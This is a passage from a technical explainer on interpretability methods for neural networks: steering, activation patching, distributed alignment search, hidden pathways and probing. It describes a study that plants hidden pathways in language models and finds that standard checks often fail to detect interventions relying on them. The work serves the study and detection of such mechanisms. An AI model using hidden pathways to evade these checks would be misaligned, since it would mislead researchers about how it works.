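| (0, 0, 1, 1), natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both B answers to A, a 100% success rate. But one of them changes only because steering activates unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. Steering can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally has to exceed 1.25 to produce a third answer, C, but only 0.75 when unit 3 is active.

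If the goal is to make the network answer A, steering has succeeded, but the experiment is misleading as evidence that the network normally reaches A this way.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off revealed which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance between the changed activation and natural ones did not help identify these interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the interventions that worked through a hidden pathway were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to keep the steered activation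 on the manifold. This may reduce damage, but according to Liu and Chen's results, closeness at the steered layer doesn't guarantee that the model reaches its answer in the normal way.

Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the answer's margin disappeared. This separated the two kinds of success well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing). When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. The test is itself an intervention, so later layers may compensate for it and distort the result.

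In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unnatural. The clearest warning came from a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions, it succeeded only 6% of the time, and about 30% of those successes depended on out-of-range neurons.

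### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described how a trained direction can mislead. In their smallest example, the input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, so the network returns x. Suppose the network runs with x = 1, but the part of its activation along (1, 1, 0) is replaced with the value from a run with x = 5. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, which makes it look as if the network stores x along (1, 1, 0). But the first number never affects the output, and the second is always 0 without the patch. The patch changes the output only because it uses the difference in the first number between the two runs to change the second.

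They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's name task. Patching all the activations of one MLP layer slightly increased the right name's lead over the wrong one. Patching only a single direction in those activations, found by DAS, reduced the lead by 46.7%. After they removed the part of that direction that couldn't affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. The same test on a direction in the residual stream changed the reduction much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average.

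Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good directions. In the small network, the third number carries x to the output, but if a researcher removes the part of its direction that can't affect the output, patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also noted that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half the lead, even if this rarely changes the answer. Both groups agree that this MLP layer contributes little to the task, but they disagree about what counts as a successful patch and whether the direction is an illusion or just a fact about how activations vary.

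A simpler check is to compare the effect of patching along the direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up approximately to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose two texts' activations differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207, because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both texts.

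Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds directions that move a model's answer further than the whole activation does when its training rewards ever larger effects. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess effect disappeared.

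This comparison flags the MLP direction in GPT-2 because intervening on the direction reduced the lead, while intervening on the whole layer did not. It doesn't require the test that Wu and colleagues criticised. But it can miss some misleading directions. In the three-number network, patching the whole activation gives 5, the same result as patching the misleading direction alone, so the direction has no excess effect.

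### A procedure for testing resistance

No single measurement distinguishes error correction from alternative explanations, but each step below rules some of them out. The steps apply to both steering and ablation unless noted otherwise.

1. Vary the dose. Start with the difference between two natural activations, then try fractions and multiples of it, and look at individual texts as well as averages. This shows whether the response has a threshold or is proportional. Effects that appear only well above the natural difference may come from damage.
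2. Compare with random and matched directions. Later layers may barely read a random direction, so the controls should include directions that follow natural variation or represent an unrelated concept. The position can serve as a control too. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions at two neighbouring tokens moved Gemma 3's activations about equally far from normal, but had very different effects on the confidence the model expressed. General disruption would not explain that difference.
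3. Record the deviation at every later layer, including its absolute length and the part along the original vector. Together with the output, these measurements distinguish absorption from dilution and from a deviation that has only changed direction.
4. Freeze normalisation and repeat the measurement, to exclude repair that comes from rescaling. The frozen run is slightly artificial, so it should accompany the ordinary one, not replace it.
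5. Ablate jointly. Remove the main part together with any components whose outputs or effects grow without it, then freeze those components instead, to find out whether their reaction carried the repair. When steering fails, freezing the components that oppose the vector serves the same purpose.
6. Follow the effect over generated text. Let the model write several full answers with the intervention on, because a restart may come hundreds of words after the first steered token. Then run the model on one of those finished texts with the intervention on and off, which separates correction by the layers from the model's response to its own words.

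This procedure can produce many chance findings. Testing 5 doses of 10 vectors at 30 layers gives 1,500 comparisons, and about 75 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no vector had any effect. Researchers should therefore choose the dose, vector and layer on one set of texts and report the effect measured on another.

### Interventions, probes and weights

Probing is the main alternative to intervening. A researcher trains a simple classifier on activations from one layer to predict something, such as whether the model will refuse a request. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a successful probe supports only the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. Something earlier in the network might affect both the activations and the refusal. To claim that changing the layer changes refusal, researchers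 have to intervene on the layer. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to find which of two iron filings is magnetised, since looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference.

Some recent evidence supports this preference for experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave AI agents the output of tools that read a model's activations, and asked them to predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The tools influenced the agents' predictions, but no tool made them more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The same kinds of tools had helped to uncover what models had learned from narrow fine-tuning, which suggests that they are better at revealing what a model represents than what its answers depend on.

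The case against ranking interventions first is that they measure a changed network. Probes read the model as it normally runs, so backups, misleading replacement values and hidden pathways can't distort them. Reading the weights can also reveal a connection that no test text activates. But a weight doesn't show how often the model uses the connection, and the nonlinear steps between the connection and the output make its effect hard to predict. Interventions also show effects only on the texts researchers try. As Joshi and colleagues point out, inducing refusal on tested prompts doesn't show that the same change would work against a new jailbreak.

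Interventions are therefore the best evidence for claims about controlling a model, but not always for claims about how it normally works. For claims about normal operation, agreement between methods with different weaknesses is stronger evidence than a large effect from one method. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) attributes the field's most overconfident recent claims to using one technique without checking it against others.

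In GPT-2's name task, Makelov and colleagues trained one residual-stream direction for its effect on the answer and calculated another from how the name-copying heads respond to the stream. Patching along the calculated direction reduced the right name's lead by 111.5%, slightly less than the 123.6% from patching the whole stream. Because they did not choose this direction for the size of its effect, its success is better evidence that the model itself uses the information there.
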